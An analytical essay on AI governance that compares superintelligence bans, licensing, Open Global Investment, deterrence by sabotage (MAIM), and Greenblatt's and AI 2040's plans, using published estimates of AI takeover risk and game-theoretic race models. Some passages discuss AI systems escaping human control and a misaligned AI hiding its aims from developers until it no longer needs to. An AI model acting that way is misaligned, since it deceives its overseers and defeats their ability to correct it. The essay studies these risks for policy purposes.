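The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence led to a podcast debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, in which the host, Liron Shapira, asked whether governments should impose such a ban. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, and Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Ball's main objection was that a law has to define what it bans. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have largely solved mathematics, sped up other sciences and become better than any person at programming and legal reasoning, without being able to take over the world. He wants people to have that system, and a badly drafted ban could prohibit it. The American bill that Sanders and Casar introduced might well do this, because it covers anything that exceeds human cognitive ability. The British bill fits Ball's distinction better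 because it defines superintelligence by its power to defeat or evade the state, but its rules on automated AI research could still cover the system he describes.

Ball also argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would then need an exception for an approved group, which would have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel of some kind". The arrangement he fears is roughly MAGIC. MIRI's treaty would avoid the cartel because it exempts no laboratory.

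Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Governments could treat AI like medicine, where a company has to satisfy independent experts that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. He also compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate before it starts building that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The developer of a very powerful AI system would have to make a similar case that people could control it. Companies could meanwhile keep improving tools such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars. Tegmark would rather get superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three.

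Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. He also objected that aviation regulators approve engine parts and company procedures, and do not ask anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. He argued that a regulator of general-purpose AI would also come under pressure to consider much more than catastrophe. If the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, Ball would expect all nine justices to say no. But a panel that included union representatives and also had to consider jobs might block a model that would do a lot of good. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and suggested starting with one requirement, that a company show its system will not overthrow the government.

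Ball would rather let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause and standards develop from experience over a decade or more. Governments could also protect physical bottlenecks, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He conceded that lawsuits work badly for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for $100 trillion of damage. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was dead, and Ball had no good answer within the liability system. DNA screening would also do nothing about an AI system that escaped control by other means.

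Ball and Tegmark also disagreed about whether AI could improve itself until nobody could stop it. Ball said that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and no technology has ever escaped human control. Tegmark said this is because people took part in every round of improvement and set the pace. Without them, he thinks, the process could resemble a nuclear chain reaction.

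Shapira asked Ball and Tegmark how likely catastrophe would be if governments added no further regulation. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies may legally release superintelligence. He and three MIT students had studied a plan for people to control a superintelligence through repeated layers of oversight, and it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Ball doubts that any large AI company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, so the two disagree partly about what companies would do. Tegmark is also more hopeful than his estimate implies, because he expects the Chinese government to forbid anything that might overthrow it.

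Ball's estimate that the risk without a policy (R₀) is 0.01% largely explains his view of regulation. At that level, even a perfect ban could prevent only one catastrophe in 10,000 possible futures. Ball most fears tyranny, in which a few people with control of AI run the state and most others have little power over their own lives, and he thinks licensing would make this substantially more likely. If a ban raised the chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. At Tegmark's 90%, an increase that small would hardly matter, so he and Ball could disagree about the ban even if they agreed about everything that is wrong with regulators.

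Others care more about the benefits that a ban would withhold. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom told a reader that developing AGI would raise people's life expectancy even if the chance of controlling it were quite small. As an example with invented numbers, if someone with 40 years left would live another 1,000 years if AGI went well and die at once if it went badly, developing it would raise that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of success were above 4%.

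The reader would refuse such a bet even at 99 to 1, because extinction is permanent and nobody has the right to take that risk for everyone else. The calculation also compares AGI now with no AGI ever, whereas most people who want a halt hope it will be temporary. Suppose AGI now has a 50% chance of going well, and waiting ten years would raise the chance to 60%. For someone with a 95% chance of surviving the wait, the delay raises expected lifespan from 500 years to at least 570. So even someone who cares only about living longer should want a delay if it improves the odds enough.

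Bostrom also thinks it "more likely that AI will be aligned than that it will be shut down". Someone who agrees has a good reason to work on alignment rather than a treaty, however much a treaty would help if states signed it.

### Research before regulation

Ball wants experience to come before rules, while the law professor Kevin Frazier wants deliberate research to come first. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) takes car safety as a model. American insurers and officials collect accident reports, which experts use to design crash tests. Regulators then update the safety standards, and new cars face harder tests. Frazier wants a similar cycle for AI, in which governments pay for research on risks, turn the findings into rules, and then fund research on whatever is still unclear.

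This research needs money, expertise and independence, and Frazier doubts that any one country would provide enough of all three. For example, planners of an American national research resource asked for $2.6 billion explicitly to keep the United States ahead in AI. Researchers who depended on that budget might find it hard to spend their time looking for dangers.

Frazier therefore wants an international body, but considers a CERN for AI unlikely to work. Several of CERN's members closed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to Geneva, and governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power would probably not do the same. He thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a better model. Its experts summarise existing research instead of doing their own, and its 195 member governments work by consensus. The panel's fifth assessment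 attracted more than 142,000 comments. It was harder to dismiss because governments with an interest in milder conclusions could challenge the drafts.

Such an AI panel would be cheap and fairly easy to set up, but it would be slow, and a report could be out of date before governments approved it. Companies hold much of the important evidence and don't have to publish it. The car example also supports the opposing case, since Frazier acknowledges that insurers began crash tests only after cars had been killing people for decades. Governments could fund the research now and still give themselves the power to stop a dangerous training run before the research is complete.

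### A democratic country in the lead

Someone who believes that advanced AI is very dangerous may still oppose a treaty because it would stop the most careful developers. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead, so that no dictatorship builds superintelligence first and they can use part of their lead to work on safety when it matters most. Under a treaty, democracies would stop and a country that cheated could overtake them.

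Bostrom agrees that a lead gives a developer time to test new safeguards, but that time may be short. The MIRI team estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which limits how long the United States could wait, and theft of a model would shorten that time. A national lead also does not stop American companies from racing each other. The government would have to make them slow down together, which would require some of the same powers as a ban.

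Other countries may also try to stop the leader from pulling ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the fear of "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government with that fear might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent trampling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

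A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was to fall behind. A lead is therefore safest when rivals believe that the leader will be careful and will not use it against them. It is hard to convince rivals of this without some kind of agreement.

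### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect rivals to resist any attempt at dominance, and they want to base a strategy on that resistance. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each knows the other would destroy it in return.

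If one state starts a project to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it whether or not the state can control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would let the state dictate terms to everyone else. Rivals could spy on the project, hack into its computers to spoil the training, damage its equipment or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this will not start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and think data centres are so easy to sabotage that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

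To make deterrence by threat of sabotage more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside them. States would also keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI, and make chips at home in case a war cut off supplies from Taiwan.

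Hendrycks and colleagues consider it highly likely that people would lose control of AI research if 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person, ran at full speed. But they expect a moratorium to fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because states would break a treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, since satellites could see it and China would respond before it succeeded. They barely examine the merits of an international laboratory, noting mainly that policymakers are less interested in it.

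The main difficulty with MAIM is that rivals have to know when to act. A training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one for the next commercial model, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, and that a lead of several months might be enough to provoke an attack. A government could strike a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long because its spies saw nothing unusual.

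*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives some precedents for sabotage. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel hacked Iran's, and the United States used cyber sabotage against North Korea's, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons. None of these targets could sabotage its attacker in return, whereas the United States and China could sabotage each other.

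The mildest forms of sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance and that developers could make their projects much harder to hack. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, and every suspicion could lead to war.

MAIM has much in common with a treaty. If states agreed on red lines and let each other see into their data centres, they would have a large part of an inspection agreement. The MIRI treaty also lets members attack a forbidden project. Unlike MAIM, it defines in advance which training runs are illegal, so a country can more easily stay within the limits without guessing what its rivals will tolerate.

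### Open Global Investment

Bostrom suggests giving rivals shares in the project so that they have less reason to sabotage it. He calls this Open Global Investment (OGI) and describes it as an improved version of the present situation, in which private companies build AI and people in many countries can buy shares in some of them. In its fullest form, with a single American company, it would work like this:

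1. The company sells shares on the stock market to people, investment funds and governments all over the world, including China's. A limit of perhaps 20% keeps any one country from owning too much.
2. Shares come in several classes. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote, while others have ten or 1,000. The company might sell the more powerful ones only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.
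3. The American government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The company can also refuse to build one, so a project needs the consent of both.
4. Governments help the company get ahead, for example with subsidies, limits on competitors' access to chips, and permission to buy its rivals.
5. The United States promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise more believable, the company puts some data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys that, if enough of them agreed, would shut the American data centres down.

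A version with several companies would leave out the special help in the fourth step and be much more like the current situation. Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

Bostrom thinks OGI compares well with an American Manhattan Project. A national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. Even if all Americans had equal shares in it, the distribution would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so. Under OGI, investors would provide much of the money, and ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the company's independence.

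Compared with a CERN for AGI, OGI would be quicker to set up, would probably work faster, and would not have to keep secrets among an international staff. Intelsat is more similar to OGI, but only states could join and they had to negotiate a treaty first. Bostrom thinks OGI's ability to start under existing company law is a great advantage if AGI may arrive within a few years. A treaty could strengthen it later.

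He also trusts American property law more than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to share atomic research, including after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off, and the British had to develop their own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

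Compensation would protect foreign shareholders' money better than their influence. The United States could take over the company, pay every foreign shareholder in full, and still be the only country in control of AGI. A pension fund might accept that, but China probably would not, so the foreign data centres and shutdown keys matter more than the property law.

The share classes could also leave most owners with little voting power. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the other 99% had one vote each, the owners of the 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Investors around the world could then own nearly the whole company without controlling it, although Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to be widely spread.

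One reader, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected to giving founders and early investors a fortune for work the reader believed had increased the risk of extinction. Bostrom answered that governments could tax very large gains more heavily but should be slow to punish people who had followed the existing rules. Another reader asked what would stop an AI system from taking over the world by itself. Bostrom said that every model of governance has this problem, and that OGI at least lets either the company or the government refuse to go ahead. That safeguard could fail if both want the profits or if neither recognises the danger.

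Bostrom presents OGI, without great confidence, as one option to compare with others, and does not address whether anyone should develop AGI. He admits that foreign shareholdings would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their projects. The single-company version would therefore need something very like the ban. The United States could license only the chosen company and press other countries to prohibit competitors. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its projects for a laboratory it jointly owned than for an American company in which it held shares.

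## How much estimated risk falls, and how that compares with technical work

Ball puts the risk from unregulated AI at about 0.01% and Tegmark puts it above 90%. When people disagree this much, comparing one person's risk estimates with and without a policy is a more useful way to judge its effect than averaging estimates from different people. Few people have published both estimates. The most detailed pairs come from a small, overlapping group around Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios of how AI might develop.

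### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorts the possible responses to misalignment by how much political will they need. The more will there is, the more time developers can spend on safety instead of on staying ahead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone is trying:

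| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and spend it on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on alignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Reduce risk with limited computing power and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
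| E | Almost nobody | Practically none | Try to create more political will |

"Handing over" here means letting AI systems continue the safety research, and eventually AI development itself, once people have some reason to trust them.

Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Greenblatt has estimated elsewhere that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. On those figures, the risk of extinction from an AI takeover is just under 2% under Plan A and about 19% under Plan E.

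Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, a scenario that compares similar plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that he put the chance of takeover there at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. The two works define the plans differently, so their figures can be combined only roughly. When they are, the estimated risk falls by about 30 percentage points from Plan E to Plan D, 25 from D to C, and only 13 from C all the way to A. On these figures, persuading a careless company to make a small effort would lower the risk more than turning a careful company's plan into an international agreement, and would presumably be much easier.

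This helps explain why Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, and why he thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies matter so much. The estimated likelihood of each plan also supports this focus. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance, while he and four other contributors to *AI 2040* give Plan A between 3% and 15%.

Suppose that a cheap safeguard cuts the risk of takeover by a tenth (an invented figure) wherever developers use it. Under Plan D, it would cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points. Since Plan D has a 28% chance of happening, that would lower the overall risk by about 1.3 points. Under Plan A, the safeguard would cut the risk by only 0.7 points, which would lower the overall risk by only another 0.1 points even if Plan A had a 15% chance.

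But the same figures support political work more than Greenblatt's recommendation might suggest. The risk is 38 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, so a campaign that made Plan A 3.3 points more likely, and Plan D 3.3 points less likely, would lower risk as much as the safeguard. Nobody has good evidence on which of the two would be harder to achieve. In a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt calls Plan A unlikely but thinks that "pushing for something like this seems worthwhile".

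### The estimates behind AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its version of Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to account for their chips and pause training. Research resumes in the open the next year and stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

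One of the authors, Eli Lifland, estimated how this plan would compare with the alternatives if the US government attempted each of them from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the results, which appear here as risks of takeover instead of chances of avoiding it:

| Plan | Time from automated programming to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: internationally verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 42% |
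| B: sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% |
| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 10% |

By these estimates, an international agreement lowers the risk by 47 points compared with a race, and by 27 compared with domestic regulation. These large reductions support the general claim that politics can do a lot to lower the risk. But they are not estimates for an international laboratory with exclusive rights, because under Plan A dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would be terrible for one company or a few to have a monopoly on AI.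 Plan B is closer to a single project, because the United States merges its main laboratories, but it puts them under the American president.

Lifland's table also leaves out a complete halt. *AI 2040* calls this Plan S and says it might be even better than Plan A, but expects the agreement to collapse within a decade or so. Citing these numbers in favour of MAGIC or the MIRI treaty therefore assumes that those designs would work about as well as a different one.

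Extra time explains only part of the differences in risk. Plan C gains five weeks over Plan D, a very approximate figure because the times are rounded, but its risk is 15 points lower. Most of that improvement must therefore come from how the company uses its time and computers. Lifland expects about 200 person-years of safety research in the race (Plan D) and a million under the agreement (Plan A), with 200,000 times as much computing power.

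Going from 200 person-years of safety research to a million takes about twelve doublings. If researchers' time accounted for the whole fall in risk from 75% to 28%, each doubling would cut the remaining risk by about 8%. Doubling safety research during a race would then lower the risk from 75% to about 69%. The effect of researchers' time is probably smaller than this, since Plan A also gives them more computers and lets them see each other's work. However, the first few doublings may reduce risk more than the last few.

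Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors' differing estimates show why he is cautious. For Plan C, Greenblatt estimates 20%, Brendan Halstead about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean about half, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen about 70%. Lifland's figure in the table is 60%, which allows for different ways of carrying out the plan.

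The authors disagree much less about Plan A. Their estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30%, far above the 7% that Greenblatt gave for his Plan A in 2025. One likely reason is that Greenblatt's plan describes ten years of strong cooperation, whereas Lifland's figures are for an attempt, which could go badly. This difference matters when multiplying the risk by the chance of adoption. If an estimate already allows for the agreement breaking down, multiplying it by the chance that the agreement holds counts the same failure twice.

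Kokotajlo's estimates fall furthest. He puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70% overall, and Hamamoto points out that he means AI systems taking control, not human extinction. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A would be about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That is a large improvement, but it would be hard to call it safe.

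All of these people helped design the plan that comes out best. They also know each other's arguments, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### Most surveys do not ask about policy

A broader group has estimated the risk, but not how policy would change it. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction risks, surveyed upcoming attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

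The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of the effects of technological progress in general, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some would not include a future in which AI systems were in charge but people's considered wishes still had a strong influence.

Each answer also includes a guess about what governments will do. For example, someone would answer 25% if they expected a 10% chance of a treaty that would cut the risk to 5%, and thought the risk without a treaty was about 27%. Someone who believes that treaties make no difference could also answer 25%, so we can't tell from the survey which view a respondent holds.

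The survey does show where respondents would put more resources. Each could choose up to three of 14 fields, and the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Because the question was about additional resources, this may not mean that respondents value political work more than technical research. A person could think technical research is the most valuable field and still leave it out because it already has more money and staff than the others.

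The respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted to spend more. They were much keener on work to stop people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. A badly governed monopoly could make that danger worse, so the survey does not straightforwardly support the laboratory or the ban.

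The organisers acknowledge that most people who work on extinction risk have already decided it is serious. One critic thought those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. He also complained that the organisers had sent out a reading list promoting work on AI-enabled seizures of power before asking people about such seizures. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the list.

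Estimates from other groups are even more scattered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven answers of zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. These are also estimates of overall risk, not risk under a treaty.

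Risk estimates quoted in the press are hard to compare because, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out, they differ in what they count as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists a 10–20% chance of extinction from Hinton, more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and a 25% chance from Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Axios adds that AI researchers may say 10% simply to express enormous uncertainty.

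Experts seem to disagree about the nature of AI as well as the size of the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that might resist. Still, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried people were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, but this does not show that learning those ideas would change their minds, since people already worried have more reason to study them. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

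If experts do fall into two groups, an average of 20% or 30% may describe almost nobody's opinion. A five-point change in a survey median is a poor reason to justify or reject a treaty. The numbers are more useful for checking whether one person's opinions are consistent. Someone who thinks the risk is 30%, and that a treaty would cut it to 10%, can work out how likely the treaty has to be before pursuing it is a better investment than research.

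### How likely an agreement has to be

The formula for overall risk, p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀, also gives the smallest chance of success (p) at which a treaty is the better investment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if the treaty holds (R₁) and 30% if it does not (R₀). With the same money and people, technical research could bring the risk down to 24% without any agreement. The political effort is the better choice if

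10p + 30(1 − p) < 24,

which is true when p is above 30%.

If a failed attempt raised R₀ to 35%, the agreement would need a 44% chance of success. If it left behind some useful inspections and lowered R₀ to 27%, a chance of 18% would be enough. In general, p has to be greater than

(R₀ − T) / (R₀ − R₁),

where T is the risk after technical work alone and R₀ is the risk after a failed attempt at an agreement.

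A failed agreement could make things worse, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo expects that if the agreement broke down, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power for the race that followed. AI could then improve so quickly that people had little time to react. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China build their new data centres where the other could easily seize them, and where the owner would destroy them before that happened. Fewer chips would accumulate under a complete halt, but *AI 2040* argues that a halt would also slow alignment research, because researchers would have only the existing models to study.

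But an agreement that lasted five years before collapsing would still have given researchers five years to work. Greenblatt also thinks Plan A would be useful even if governments carried it out partly or badly. So failure could raise or lower R₀, depending on when it happens and what the parties leave behind.

The published estimates of p are all below 30%. Hamamoto reports the authors' range for Plan A as 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare. In the invented example, technical work would reduce risk more at any of these probabilities, unless a failed attempt at an agreement did some good.

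A campaign should get credit only for how much it raises the chance of an agreement, though. Suppose there is already a 10% chance of an agreement, and technical work would cut the risk by a fifth either way, from 30% to 24% without an agreement and from 10% to 8% with one. The technical work would then lower the overall risk by 5.6 percentage points. To match that, a campaign would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 28 points, from 10% to 38%, which is a lot to expect of any campaign.

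Assuming that technical work would cut the risk by a fifth may be too generous. Lifland's table implies that each doubling of safety research cuts the risk by 8%, and at that rate a one-fifth cut would take about seven times as much research. In the same example, one doubling would lower the overall risk by about 2.2 percentage points, and a campaign could match that by making an agreement 11 percentage points more likely. The comparison therefore depends as much on how productive an extra researcher is as on how strongly governments resist an agreement, and there is little good data on either.

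### Whether treaties and research compete

Political work and technical research compete for only some of the same people, although the calculations so far have treated them as alternatives. Those who attended the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money, and a researcher who moves to Washington to work on a treaty is no longer running experiments. But many people who could help negotiate an agreement with China could not do alignment research, and vice versa.

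The more important connection is that an agreement to slow down is meant to give researchers time. In the invented example, R₁ was 10% only because research went well while the agreement was in force. Without any research, R₁ would have stayed close to 30%. Research without the agreement lowered the risk only to 24%, because there was not enough time to do more.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months would probably not be enough. A capable AI system with the wrong aims might realise that its aims are wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot rely on finding and fixing each fault through tests. They may also have to stop more than once and train a model again with a different design. Part of the safety tax may be extra time, because a safe system may take longer to build.

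Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem, even in ten years. He hopes that developers can first make AI researchers of about human ability that are really trying to help. A billion of them, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might then solve the rest in a few years. If they did not, Plan A would allow the pause to continue as long as necessary. Without such an agreement, he does not expect anyone to solve the problem in time.

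Soares has less confidence in this use of AI. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that people who use AI systems to work on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers and then push ahead. He would rather shut development down, but he thinks Plan A might help by producing evidence that persuades world leaders to do so. Technical research would then make the treaty possible, even if the research found only that alignment was too hard.

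Research can also help an agreement in practical ways. Engineers still have to develop and test the devices that would let inspectors confirm that a data centre is only running existing models, not training new ones. Kokotajlo encourages people who understand hardware to work on this now, and the work can begin without a treaty. However, research could make an agreement less likely. If a company published a method that made its models appear safe, governments would see less reason to negotiate, whether or not the method worked on stronger models.

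Government rules can also increase the amount of safety research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested several possible US rules, including one requiring companies to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety work that outsiders could examine. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He wanted to cut this to something like 10%, which would slow the race and leave more computing power for safety research and customers. Either rule would bring some of the benefit of an agreement without needing China's consent.

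A permanent ban is different, because it could work even if alignment research failed completely. It would substitute for the research as never flying substitutes for safe aircraft. Research could also substitute for the ban. If someone found a cheap, reliable way to align superintelligence and every developer used it, a treaty would do little more to prevent AI from escaping control, though it might still help prevent wars or seizures of power.

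Few people expect either to succeed that completely. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", according to Axios.

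## Whether one laboratory would develop AI more safely than several

An agreement to slow down could leave many developers, as in *AI 2040*, or only one, as in MAGIC. Several researchers have built mathematical models of the argument that developers take less care when they race. The models make it easier to see what the argument depends on.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

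A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, a weak team can rarely win by skipping precautions, but if µ is 0.1, the more reckless team nearly always wins.

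If two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level, *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is ½, so each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*.

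Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
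|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 25% | 40% |

**More teams** always raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the risk stays at zero until there are more than µ/*e* teams, then rises with each new team. When teams know only their own capability, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut safety. At full enmity, going from two teams to three lowers the risk only if µ is above about 5, where the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues say that more teams certainly make things worse when µ is low, but under their formula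 a third team slightly lowers the risk even at low µ if enmity is below 1/7.

**More hostility** never lowers the risk. It raises it in every case except where the teams are already taking full precautions.

**More information** has mixed effects. The teams are safest when they know nothing. But with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if µ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous if µ is higher.

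In the model, a single team gains nothing by cutting corners, so the risk is zero. This result depends on the assumptions that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed, and that it knows how safe its AI is. Even without rivals, a real laboratory could be unable to make its AI completely safe and could misjudge how safe it is. The model therefore supports the claim that racing adds risk, but not the claim that little risk would remain without a race.

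A ban would also have to stop careless developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If only the careful programmes obeyed a ban, the others would keep racing. However, the formula for the leader's safety suggests that a ban need not stop every project. A laboratory whose lead is at least *e* takes full precautions, so keeping secret projects far behind would help almost as much as preventing them, provided that the laboratory could tell how far behind they were.

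### Luck, shared danger and falling behind

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the better score wins. A state half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% of the time when *m* is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to determine the winner.

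Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they may cut safety drastically if they learn they are level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in that range. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspections might prevent that kind of race even if the projects stayed separate, but they could make a close race more dangerous.

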